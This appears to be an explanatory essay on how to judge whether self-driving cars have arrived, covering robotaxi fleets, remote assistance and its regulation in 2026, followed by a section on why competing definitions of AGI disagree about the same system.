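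In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recounts losing a bet he made at even odds in early 2016, that self-driving ride sharing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He then made similar bets about a dozen times, because everyone he talked to disagreed with him. At the deadline, he thought the service in Phoenix in 2022 was the first that might have met the terms, and he expected that reaching 10 cities would take at least a couple more years.

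Christiano's terms were vaguer than Brooks's, as his own doubt about Phoenix shows. Waymo announced that it had opened its service there to the public in 2020, two years before the date he gives. The vagueness didn't matter because the outcome was so far from the threshold that he would have lost under any reasonable reading. If there had been nine or eleven candidate cities, the two sides would have needed to agree on what "available" meant.

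People have interpreted Urmson's forecasts differently. In 2019 he predicted small-scale deployments within five years, after which the technology would phase in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this to mean that Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. A reader replied that Urmson seemed to be forecasting tens of thousands of Level 4 vehicles without safety drivers within five years, and quoted an interview in which Urmson gave that number. Brooks accused the reader of "mining words", but his own reading isn't much better supported, because the forecast he relied on was about how long the technology would take to spread and didn't mention Level 5. The forecast of tens of thousands of vehicles was specific enough to check, and it was wrong, since Waymo had only about 4,000 even in late 2026.

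The programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood have an open bet on whether Level 5 cars will be commercially available by the start of 2030. Carmack bet that they will be. Atwood will win easily if no company claims to have reached Level 5 by then. The bet would be harder to settle if a company claimed Level 5 for a car that sometimes gets stuck. Carmack could cite SAE's rule that one difficult road doesn't lower a system's level, while Atwood could reply that a car that regularly gets stuck cannot drive wherever a typical person can. The standard has no test that would settle the question, so they would have to agree on one or appoint a judge.

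### Where robotaxis operated in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, three US companies were carrying passengers in cars they called robotaxis. Most of the details below come from Understanding Robots.

| Service | Who is in the car besides passengers | Where passengers can go |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco | Nobody | Across the city |
| Tesla, San Francisco Bay Area | A safety driver at the wheel | A large area from San Jose to Berkeley |
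| Tesla, Texas | Nobody in some cars; the number is not public | A general taxi service |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | Nobody | A fixed list of places, such as hotels and the airport |
| Zoox, San Francisco | Nobody | About a dozen destinations from one storefront, unless the rider has an invitation |

Waymo is by far the largest, with around 4,000 vehicles, and operates in several cities. It reported more than 270 million driverless miles up to July 2026. Axios gives 200 million, but this seems to be a round number from a Waymo blog post about its "first 200 million" miles, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the larger figure.

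Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base. Its driverless fleet in Texas had about 25 cars in April. Tesla had 181 cars registered there for its robotaxi service at the end of July and 578 by about October, counting cars with and without a person on board. It had also registered 158 Cybercabs there. Because Cybercabs have no steering wheel or pedals, Understanding Robots concludes that the driverless fleet in Texas must have at least 158 cars, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Tesla also has some driverless cars in Florida. In California, regulators have so far required it to keep a safety driver at the wheel.

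Amazon's Zoox had about 100 of its purpose-built vehicles across the country. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), it received federal approval in July to charge for rides, subject to state and local approval. The federal approval lets it deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years. Its rides had been free until then, so they would not have met Brooks's requirement that the public pay.

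Hand-picked routes and safety drivers change the test conditions and make a good result much less informative. The newsletter writer took five robotaxi rides in San Francisco, three with Waymo and one each with Zoox and Tesla, and found them all basically flawless. But he gave little weight to the Zoox and Tesla rides, because Zoox may have chosen easy routes and Tesla had a person ready to correct mistakes.

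He also thinks that passengers can't learn much about safety from their own rides, and a rough calculation supports him. He says that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. Suppose the figure is 50,000 miles, and a robotaxi is ten times worse, with one serious crash every 5,000 miles. Somebody who takes 100 rides of five miles each travels 500 miles. The chance that they see no serious crash is

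$$e^{-500/5000} \approx 0.90,$$

so nine out of ten such passengers would have nothing to complain about. With 270 million miles, on the other hand, a fleet that was only as safe as those human drivers would have had about 5,400 serious crashes. A real difference from human drivers should be easy to detect in that much data. There is no comparable data yet for Tesla's driverless cars.

### Whether self-driving cars have arrived

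Waymo's driverless taxis meet the three conditions in Brooks's 2019 post. Passengers in San Francisco choose a destination, pay, and ride through ordinary traffic with no safety driver. But in the same post, Brooks also required that people be able to go anywhere a normal taxi could take them, and wrote that to call anything less a taxi would be "redefining what a taxi is". Zoox clearly fails this requirement because it serves only fixed destinations. Waymo meets it for most trips within a city but not for trips far outside its service area, so whether Waymo qualifies depends on which part of the post a reader applies.

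Other criteria give clearer answers. Waymo considers its service to be Level 4, so driverless cars have arrived if Level 4 in several cities is enough. They haven't arrived if the criterion is Level 5, since none of these companies claims that its service works wherever a person can drive. They also haven't arrived if the criterion is Urmson's old hope that a teenager wouldn't need a driving licence.

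Those who think sceptics have raised the bar can point to how the objections have changed since 2019. The obvious objection to any robotaxi then was that it had a safety person inside. Waymo has since removed that person from thousands of cars, and many critics now object that the cars work only in some places. In a June 2025 interview, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argued for a simple criterion: "either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't." He called everything else nuance, although he acknowledged in the same answer that Waymo had not reached Level 5.

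Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, uses a much more demanding criterion. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving was not "near done", because to him it meant self-driving at such a scale that people don't need a driving licence. He accepted that the technology had crossed some threshold and now felt real. He isn't a neutral judge, given his time at Tesla and his view that its approach is more scalable than Waymo's. But Urmson had already hoped people wouldn't need licences when he was on the industry's side, so Karpathy didn't invent the criterion to deny Waymo its success.

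This also supports the view that companies have lowered the standard. Musk promised a drive across the country and naps at the wheel, and Dolgov's criterion requires neither. A company could meet it with one empty car on one easy street. Using the name "Full Self-Driving" for a car that needs a supervising driver lowers the standard further, because that car would fail even Dolgov's criterion.

However, it is hard to fault either side as a whole. Musk made the boldest promises, but Waymo runs the largest service and isn't responsible for what the head of another company said. Sceptics differ too. A critic who has asked for Level 5 all along is being consistent, while one who asked in 2019 only for the safety driver to be removed, and now demands Level 5 without admitting the change, has moved the goalposts.

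Christiano's bet is useful because he and his opponents agreed on its terms in 2016, before there was any success to explain away. They settled on ride sharing in 10 US cities, which is far more than a trial in Phoenix but well short of Level 5. The bet reflects only one group's view, and they may have chosen the number to make the odds fair. Still, it suggests that informed people on both sides would have seen a service in 10 cities as an important achievement at the time, even if the cars couldn't drive everywhere. Supporters of such a service can fairly say that it would come years late, but critics should not dismiss it just because it falls short of Level 5.

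Companies can also try to raise the standard their rivals must meet. When Waymo argued in August 2026 that safe driving requires several kinds of sensor as well as detailed maps, Axios observed that the standards it favours suit its strengths and would be harder for newer rivals to meet. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo says its models' perception was far better with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) than with any of them missing, and it may be right. But if Tesla's cars crashed as rarely as Waymo's over hundreds of millions of driverless miles, it would be unreasonable to deny that they were self-driving because they lacked lidar.

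## Whether remote assistance counts against a car's autonomy

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel may still get help from people in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away. Dmitri Dolgov's criterion, whether a car needs a human driver behind the wheel, does not cover this help. Some critics suspect that these people do much of the work credited to the software. The companies reply that their staff only give advice and that the car does the driving.

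A person elsewhere can help a car in two ways. In *remote assistance*, they give the car information or advice while its own system keeps driving. In *remote driving*, they directly control the steering, brakes or speed.

Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from an investigation by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and its answer is typical. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's staff can give a truck information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver, but cannot drive it. The seven replies are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of how the help is supposed to work than of how well it works.

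### One request, step by step

Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, gives the example of roadworks where traffic cones narrow two lanes to one, but some of the cones are out of line or have fallen over. Together with the companies' descriptions, his example goes like this:

1. The car's system cannot tell with enough confidence which lane is open. It slows down and, if possible, moves to the side of its lane.
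2. The system sends a request along with its camera and sensor data. The request may contain a specific question or a plan for somebody to approve.
3. Software passes the request to a free agent who has qualified to handle that kind of problem.
4. The agent looks at the scene and answers, for example, that the right lane is closed and the left one is open.
5. The system compares the answer with what its own sensors detect. It then follows the advice, waits, asks again or rejects it.
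6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

In its reply to Markey, Waymo wrote that its system sends requests even when it could confidently carry on, and that it resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Agents answer within seconds. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. In one case Waymo describes, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

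Other companies' agents seem to have more say. May Mobility's staff can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", which is more like giving permission than supplying information. At Motional, an agent can suggest two lane changes in a row to get a car out of a blocked pick-up area.

All the companies emphasise that the system can reject the advice as a last check. This check works best for things the system can detect by itself, such as a cyclist in the way. It works less well for the question that prompted the request, such as which lane is open, because the system could not determine the answer with certainty.

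### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive the cars remotely. Tesla describes this in its reply as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. An agent can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Agents can also nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its route or restart its systems.

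Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has developed a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. A person who decides when the car moves and at what angle is doing something very like driving, though Waymo calls the tool an additional safeguard. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

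Remote driving is much more sensitive than remote advice to *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person. A remote driver reacts to a picture that is already slightly old, and the command takes time to travel back. If each direction takes 250 milliseconds, the car moves for half a second before a command takes effect, even if the driver reacts instantly. That is about 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 6.7 metres at 30 mph, so a low speed limit makes remote driving much less dangerous. The delay matters less for advice such as "the left lane is open", which will usually still be true half a second later.

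### What the companies disclosed

Markey published his findings at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The table combines them with the companies' replies. The delays are one-way, and they are averages unless marked otherwise.

| Company | Delay in milliseconds | Where the agents work | Can agents drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania | No |
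| May Mobility | 100–140; 500 at worst | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, but it has the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States | No |

Markey's office treats the range of delays as a serious safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Most of the companies don't allow remote driving, so the research has little relevance to them. Outdated information could still occasionally mislead an agent, for instance if a traffic light changed just after the car sent a picture of it.

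All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get remote help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information. May Mobility added that the companies measure help differently, so the numbers would not be comparable. Waymo also argued that the number of requests is irrelevant to its system's performance, because the system resolves most of them alone.

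Waymo is right that a count of requests would exaggerate how much its cars need people. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, a figure that would largely avoid this problem. Waymo provided neither figure and said only that its rate of requests per mile had fallen materially.

Motional did publish one trend, a fall in the share of its remote interactions that involved unusual stationary obstacles, from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars got better at going around such obstacles, but the total number of interactions may not have fallen. The share could also have dropped this much if help with other problems had increased enough.

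The few older figures are hard to interpret. In his original letter to the companies (2026), Markey cited a 2021 Reuters report in which a former Waymo operator said he had intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements (occasions when its driving system was switched off) in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Markey considered the gap unexplained. The two figures may well measure different things, since an agent can advise a car without switching off its system. Thirty interventions a day is also hard to judge without knowing how many miles the operator's cars drove.

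### A ceiling on Waymo's remote help

Waymo's staffing figures limit how much help its cars can get, even if we don't know how many requests they make. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, and that the company's cars drove more than four million miles a week.

Seventy people on duty around the clock make $70 \times 24 \times 7 = 11{,}760$ agent-hours a week. Dividing four million miles by this gives about 340 miles of driving for every agent-hour. If the cars average 15 mph, including stops at traffic lights, 340 miles takes nearly 23 hours. If each agent helps one car at a time, agents can therefore be helping for at most

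$$\frac{11{,}760}{4{,}000{,}000 / 15} \approx 4.4\%$$

of the driving time. The 15 mph is an assumption. At 10 mph the ceiling would be 2.9%, and at 25 mph it would be 7.4%. If agents could help two cars at once, each figure would double.

The true share is probably well below the ceiling, because agents cannot be busy every second. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, the police and towing. People are therefore very unlikely to be secretly driving most of Waymo's cars, because at 15 mph an average of nearly 1,600 cars would be driving at any moment, with only 70 people to help them.

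But help could take up little time and still be frequent. If each answer took 30 seconds, agents could give about 1.4 million answers in 11,760 hours a week, or three or four for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The ceiling also doesn't measure how much each answer mattered, since a five-second answer can decide whether a car finishes its trip or blocks a junction.

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, also used remote assistance. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received it 2–4% of the time. The New York Times had reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Both figures can be true if the interventions were short. At 15 mph, five miles takes 20 minutes, and 3% of that is 36 seconds. Most people would probably find "every five miles" much more worrying than "3% of the time", though both could describe the same car.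 Waymo's 4.4% ceiling does not show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did, because it is a maximum and Cruise's figure is an estimate of actual use.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented failure of remote assistance happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

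The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and no crash occurred. By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether the agent had seen outdated information because of a slow connection. According to the NTSB, the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines cannot explain this mistake. It is unclear from the NTSB's account whether the connection was slow.

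Waymo had told Markey that its system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. That safeguard may have been of little use here, because the road ahead of the car was apparently clear and the agent's mistake was about the meaning of the bus's signals, on which the system had requested help. "Advice, not control" is an accurate description, since nobody in Michigan touched the steering or the brakes, but the advice seems to have determined what the car did.

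The car would not necessarily have done better without helpers. It might have kept waiting, or it might eventually have driven past the bus anyway. Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses before. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo found that a software problem had contributed to incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then kept going. It updated the software in November 2025, two months before the mistake in Austin.

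Another case shows a more usual division of work between the car and the remote agent. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The braking happened too quickly for remote advice to matter. Waymo says that, by design, agents have no role in avoiding collisions as they happen.

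### Too many requests in San Francisco

Remote help can also fail when too many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the office of California state senator Dave Cortese. Emergency workers who tried to contact robotaxi companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. Cortese was promoting a bill to regulate these companies, so he had a reason to choose striking figures.

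Soon after the power cut, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm this. With lights out across the city, the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them. The company said its cars had still got through more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day.

Suppose 1,000 cars send a request within a minute, 70 agents are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Each agent then has about 14 requests, and the last cars in the queue wait about seven minutes. On an ordinary day, the same 70 agents might answer within seconds. A weekly average such as the 4.4% ceiling cannot show how long cars would wait during a surge.

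The power cut is stronger evidence of dependence on people than the Austin case. Many of the cars could probably have crossed the junctions safely without help, but their software was set to ask first. Waymo could let them ask less often, but then they would make more mistakes on the road. How much help a car gets therefore depends on how cautious its maker is as well as on what the car can do.

### Five criteria of autonomy

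People who disagree about remote assistance often have different criteria in mind. At least five are possible:

- *Control* is about who steers, brakes and accelerates from moment to moment.
- *Initiation* is about who starts the exchange. Either the car's system requests help, or a person watches the car and decides when to step in.
- *Frequency* is how often help comes, counted per mile, per trip or as a share of driving time.
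- *Independence* is about what happens if the helpers vanish. The cars might carry on, pull over safely or stop in the middle of the road.
- *Responsibility* is about who must answer for the result if something goes wrong.

Comparing robotaxis with human pilots and drivers is a good test of these criteria because everyone agrees that the pilot flies the plane and the driver drives the car.

| Criterion | Pilot with air traffic control | Driver phoning a friend | Waymo |
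|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The pilot | The driver | The car's system |
| Initiation | Either side | The driver | The car's system |
| Frequency | On every controlled flight | Now and then | Not disclosed; at most about 4.4% of driving time at 15 mph |
| Independence | The pilot can land by following set procedures | The driver decides alone | By design, cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over |
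| Responsibility | The pilot, and controllers for their own mistakes | The driver | Waymo |

A pilot can get frequent help and still be in charge of the plane. Controllers speak to pilots on every airline flight, often without being asked, and pilots normally have to follow their instructions. If autonomy depended on how often help comes or who initiates it, airline pilots would be less autonomous than Waymo's cars. Miller uses this comparison to defend Waymo, since controllers help pilots without flying the planes.

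But controllers mostly tell pilots things they cannot see for themselves, such as where other planes are going. In Austin, the agent was interpreting a scene that the car's own cameras had recorded. We would doubt the ability of a pilot who needed the tower to identify an object straight ahead of her, even if she operated all the controls herself. The comparison is therefore good evidence that outside help doesn't take away control, but it does little to show that the car is as capable as a pilot.

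Miller also likes the comparison with phoning a friend on a quiz show, where the contestant gets advice but is still responsible for the answer. A driver who rings a friend to ask whether a confusing sign allows parking is still driving. If he rang every five miles to ask which lane was open, he would still be driving, but his passengers might reasonably doubt his ability. If the friend wrongly told him that a bus was not a school bus and he illegally passed it, the police would fine him, not the friend. The driver keeps control and responsibility however often he calls, but how often he calls and what he asks affect how much people trust his ability.

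To test independence, imagine that all the agents of a robotaxi fleet go offline for an hour. Its cars average 15 mph and, to keep going, need an answer from a person once every 50 miles on average. If these needs arise at random, the share of cars that get through the hour without getting stuck is

$$e^{-15/50} \approx 0.74.$$

If the cars need an answer every 5 miles instead, only about 5% of them get through ($e^{-15/5} \approx 0.05$). The stuck cars in both fleets might all park safely and harm nobody, but after an hour the first fleet would still be a working taxi service and the second would have practically shut down.

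This example shows two meanings of independence that people often confuse. Markey's office argues that cars which stop when they lose contact are clearly reliant on their remote helpers. Zoox told Markey that its system can operate fully without a connection, including pulling over by itself. Both can be right, because Markey is talking about finishing the journey and Zoox is talking mainly about staying safe.

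A company could estimate this kind of independence from its records by counting how often a car stayed stuck until an answer came. This count would be much more informative than the raw number of requests, and it would leave out requests that the system resolved alone, which Waymo says are the vast majority.

Responsibility is the least useful of the five for judging ability. When Waymo says its system is "responsible" for driving, it means the system performs the task, since software cannot pay a fine. In Austin, both the software and the agent were working for Waymo, so the company is responsible for the result whichever was at fault. Responsibility does, however, distinguish a robotaxi from a privately owned Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

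### Waymo's claim and the replies to it

Waymo testified to the Senate that it provides "fully autonomous, Level 4 trips". Its case is mainly that its remote agents respond only to requests and do not control the cars. They do not watch particular cars, and the system can reject their suggestions. This is a good case under SAE's definitions, because giving advice is not driving and the cars are designed to reach a safe stop by themselves.

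Tesla's remote driving does not automatically disqualify its driverless cars either. A car that comes to a safe stop by itself has done what Level 4 requires, even if a person then moves it, but a car that needs a person to get it to safety has not. Whether Tesla's agents ever have to get a car to safety therefore matters more than the 10 mph limit. Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote help played a part. Tesla did not answer that question, and Motional replied that it had had none.

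One of Markey's two main objections is that in practice it can be hard to distinguish operating a vehicle from giving its system specific directives. The Austin case supports him, because a single word from the agent apparently had the same effect as pressing the accelerator. But the two still differ, because a remote driver might make the car hit a pedestrian that its sensors detect, while an agent who wrongly says "No" cannot, provided the final check works.

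His other objection is that frequent help from people undermines the companies' claims about autonomy, even if nobody is driving remotely. This objection depends on how often people help, but the companies won't release the figures, so neither he nor they can show whether the frequency counts against them. Waymo's ceiling rules out the most extreme suspicion about Waymo, but there is no similar calculation for Tesla, which told Markey where its remote centres are but not how many people work in them.

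Andrej Karpathy raised a similar doubt in his October 2025 interview. He found driverless cars a little deceptive because, in a sense, the companies had moved the person out of passengers' sight rather than removing them. He said he didn't know how involved these people were. By Waymo's figures, 70 agents were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, so Waymo cannot simply have moved each driver to an office. But Karpathy is right that passengers can't tell from an empty driver's seat who else is involved.

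Miller replies to the critics that asking for help is a sign of good design. No company can prepare a car for every situation, and a car that can't ask for help in an unfamiliar one has to freeze or guess. This is a strong argument for having remote agents. It is a weaker argument that using them doesn't count against a car's autonomy, because a sensible safety measure can still show where a system's abilities end.

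Whether critics who bring up remote assistance are moving the goalposts depends on what they previously required or assumed. Rodney Brooks's 2019 conditions for a driverless taxi ruled out a safety driver but did not mention helpers elsewhere. Someone who adopted those conditions then and now demands that nobody help from an office has added a requirement. But many people assumed that a driverless car worked alone. When they find out about the remote agents, they learn something about the conditions of the test, as in James Moor's example of the hidden operator. That operator did everything, whereas Waymo's agents do a little, so the discovery should lower these people's opinion of the car much less.

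The agents were never a secret, and Miller points out that Waymo publicly described their work in May 2024. But he criticises the industry for preferring not to draw attention to them, which makes it easier for critics to present ordinary facts as a scandal.

### How the law draws the line

Legislators have had to decide which kinds of human help are compatible with autonomy. California's existing law defines an autonomous vehicle as one that meets SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. It defines the technology as being able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Because this definition depends on capability, a car that could drive unmonitored would still qualify while someone was monitoring it.

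A new California law, SB 1246, regulates the people who help autonomous vehicles remotely. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) gives the definitions from the June version of the bill. That version defined remote assistance as giving a vehicle information, advice or revised goals, and expressly excluded remote driving. It defined a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who took over driving in real time, for example by braking or steering, when the system could not continue.

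The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance has legal consequences. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the final law requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. An earlier version would have applied similar rules to remote assistants, according to the Office of Senator Cortese. That version would have stopped Waymo from using its agents in the Philippines to help cars in California. The final law apparently allows this, as long as the agents only give advice.

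Much of SB 1246 is about independence. It requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could happen at once, which was the key issue in the San Francisco power cut. They must also send local technicians when they can't recover cars remotely after a fleet-wide failure. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that companies will face penalties if their vehicles block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.

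Germany built remote help into its definition of an autonomous vehicle when it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The vehicle must be able to drive by itself in an approved area, but it must also have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the driving system off and approve manoeuvres. When the system can't continue within the traffic rules, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor. It must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. If the radio connection fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop, even if it could continue without help.

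The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter about monitoring. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediately intervening in the driving. Agents who wait for requests, as Waymo's do, would not prevent a car from meeting this test. A person who watched live video of the car, ready to brake, would prevent it even if they never braked. The car would also fail the test while a remote driver moved it at 10 mph.

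The three laws differ most over a car that drives perfectly while somebody in an office watches it with a hand on a stop button. In California, it can be an autonomous vehicle because the definition depends on what the technology can do. German law requires somebody who can switch the system off. In the UK, the car is not travelling autonomously if that person is watching in order to step in immediately.

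## Why definitions of AGI disagree about the same system

People can agree about what a robotaxi does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous. A similar disagreement arose over artificial general intelligence (AGI) in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although the model had nearly completed its games under one set of conditions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

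Both men benefit if people believe them, since one helps run the company that made Astra and the other sells the chips that such models run on. They may still be right, but nobody can check without a definition. OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018, but Brockman gave a personal opinion instead of using that definition. His opinion is also not the formal declaration that matters for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

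### How the term changed

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. He used it to mean AI that could rival the human brain and replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel, Legg and the entrepreneur Peter Voss then popularised it, apparently without knowing about Gubrud's paper.

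They used it to distinguish their aim, a machine that could think about anything, from programs built for one task. Goertzel told the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines. He and his colleagues expected machines to move past the human level, which he considers "an arbitrary point". A name for a research aim doesn't need a precise threshold, so the vagueness did little harm until people began to ask whether anyone had reached AGI.

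Later definitions covered less than Gubrud's, which included physical work. Some early proposals for testing AGI also included it. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Many later definitions count only cognitive tasks, so a system without a body can qualify. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, work that nobody pays for doesn't count, and a system can qualify even if it fails at much of the paid work.

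These changes made the definition easier to satisfy overall, but not at every step. Paid work includes plumbing and nursing, so the charter can be harder to satisfy than a definition about cognitive tasks. Suppose desk work makes up 60% of the value of all work and physical work makes up 40%. A system that outperforms people at four-fifths of the desk work and none of the physical work covers only 48% of the total, which is less than most work even though it includes most desk work. The charter also requires a system to outperform people, while many other definitions require it only to match them.

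Other people have raised the bar for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. People who complain that the bar has fallen or risen can both be right, because they have different definitions in mind.

Wording also strongly affects forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but gave even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

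### What the main definitions count

Agüera y Arcas's definition is the easiest to satisfy. Musser explains that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow area, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

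Agüera y Arcas thinks that a system that masters language can go on to many other tasks, because predicting the next word of any text requires learning a great deal about the world. The human brain seems to be a counterexample, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. He replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models. That may be true, but his definition still needs some minimum level of ability. Without one, even the 1960s chatbot ELIZA might qualify as AGI, because it would respond to anything people typed.

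DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework, grades both dimensions. A narrow system and a general one can each be at any of five levels, which the framework ties to the performance of skilled adults:

- *Emerging*: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- *Competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- *Expert*: at least as good as the 90th percentile.
- *Virtuoso*: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
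- *Superhuman*: better than everyone.

"Levels of AGI" places a general system at a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The paper rated the leading language models of its time as Emerging, and described Competent, the next level up, as closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The levels let people discuss progress without agreeing on one threshold for AGI. However, the paper describes what a good set of tests would look like without providing one, so two people could still put the same model at different levels.

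OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work a system can do instead of by its abilities. Defenders of this definition can argue that AI matters to society mainly because of its effect on work, so a definition should measure that effect. But a machine can replace workers without matching their intelligence. Self-service tills replaced many cashiers because they were cheap and customers agreed to scan their own shopping. The definition is also very hard to apply, because it requires comparing a system with people across a large part of the economy.

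Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors proposed a more testable definition in 2025. They define AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of testing people. The list has ten domains, including mathematics, visual processing, working memory and long-term memory storage. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage.

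The total can be misleading. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90, which sounds close to AGI. But it might forget everything it learned at work each day, which most employers would consider a serious handicap in a permanent employee. The researchers also chose to weight the ten domains equally, though no one has measured how important each one is.

As Chollet argued about chess, a skill that shows general ability in a person may not show it in a machine. A language model has seen almost every word many times during training, so a large vocabulary is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues more generally that validating a test on people does not validate it for machines.

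François Chollet's definition, the basis of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, measures how efficiently a system learns something new, to avoid rewarding stored knowledge. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, also judges a system by how efficiently it learns, but he considers its whole training. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. He thinks it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason much better.

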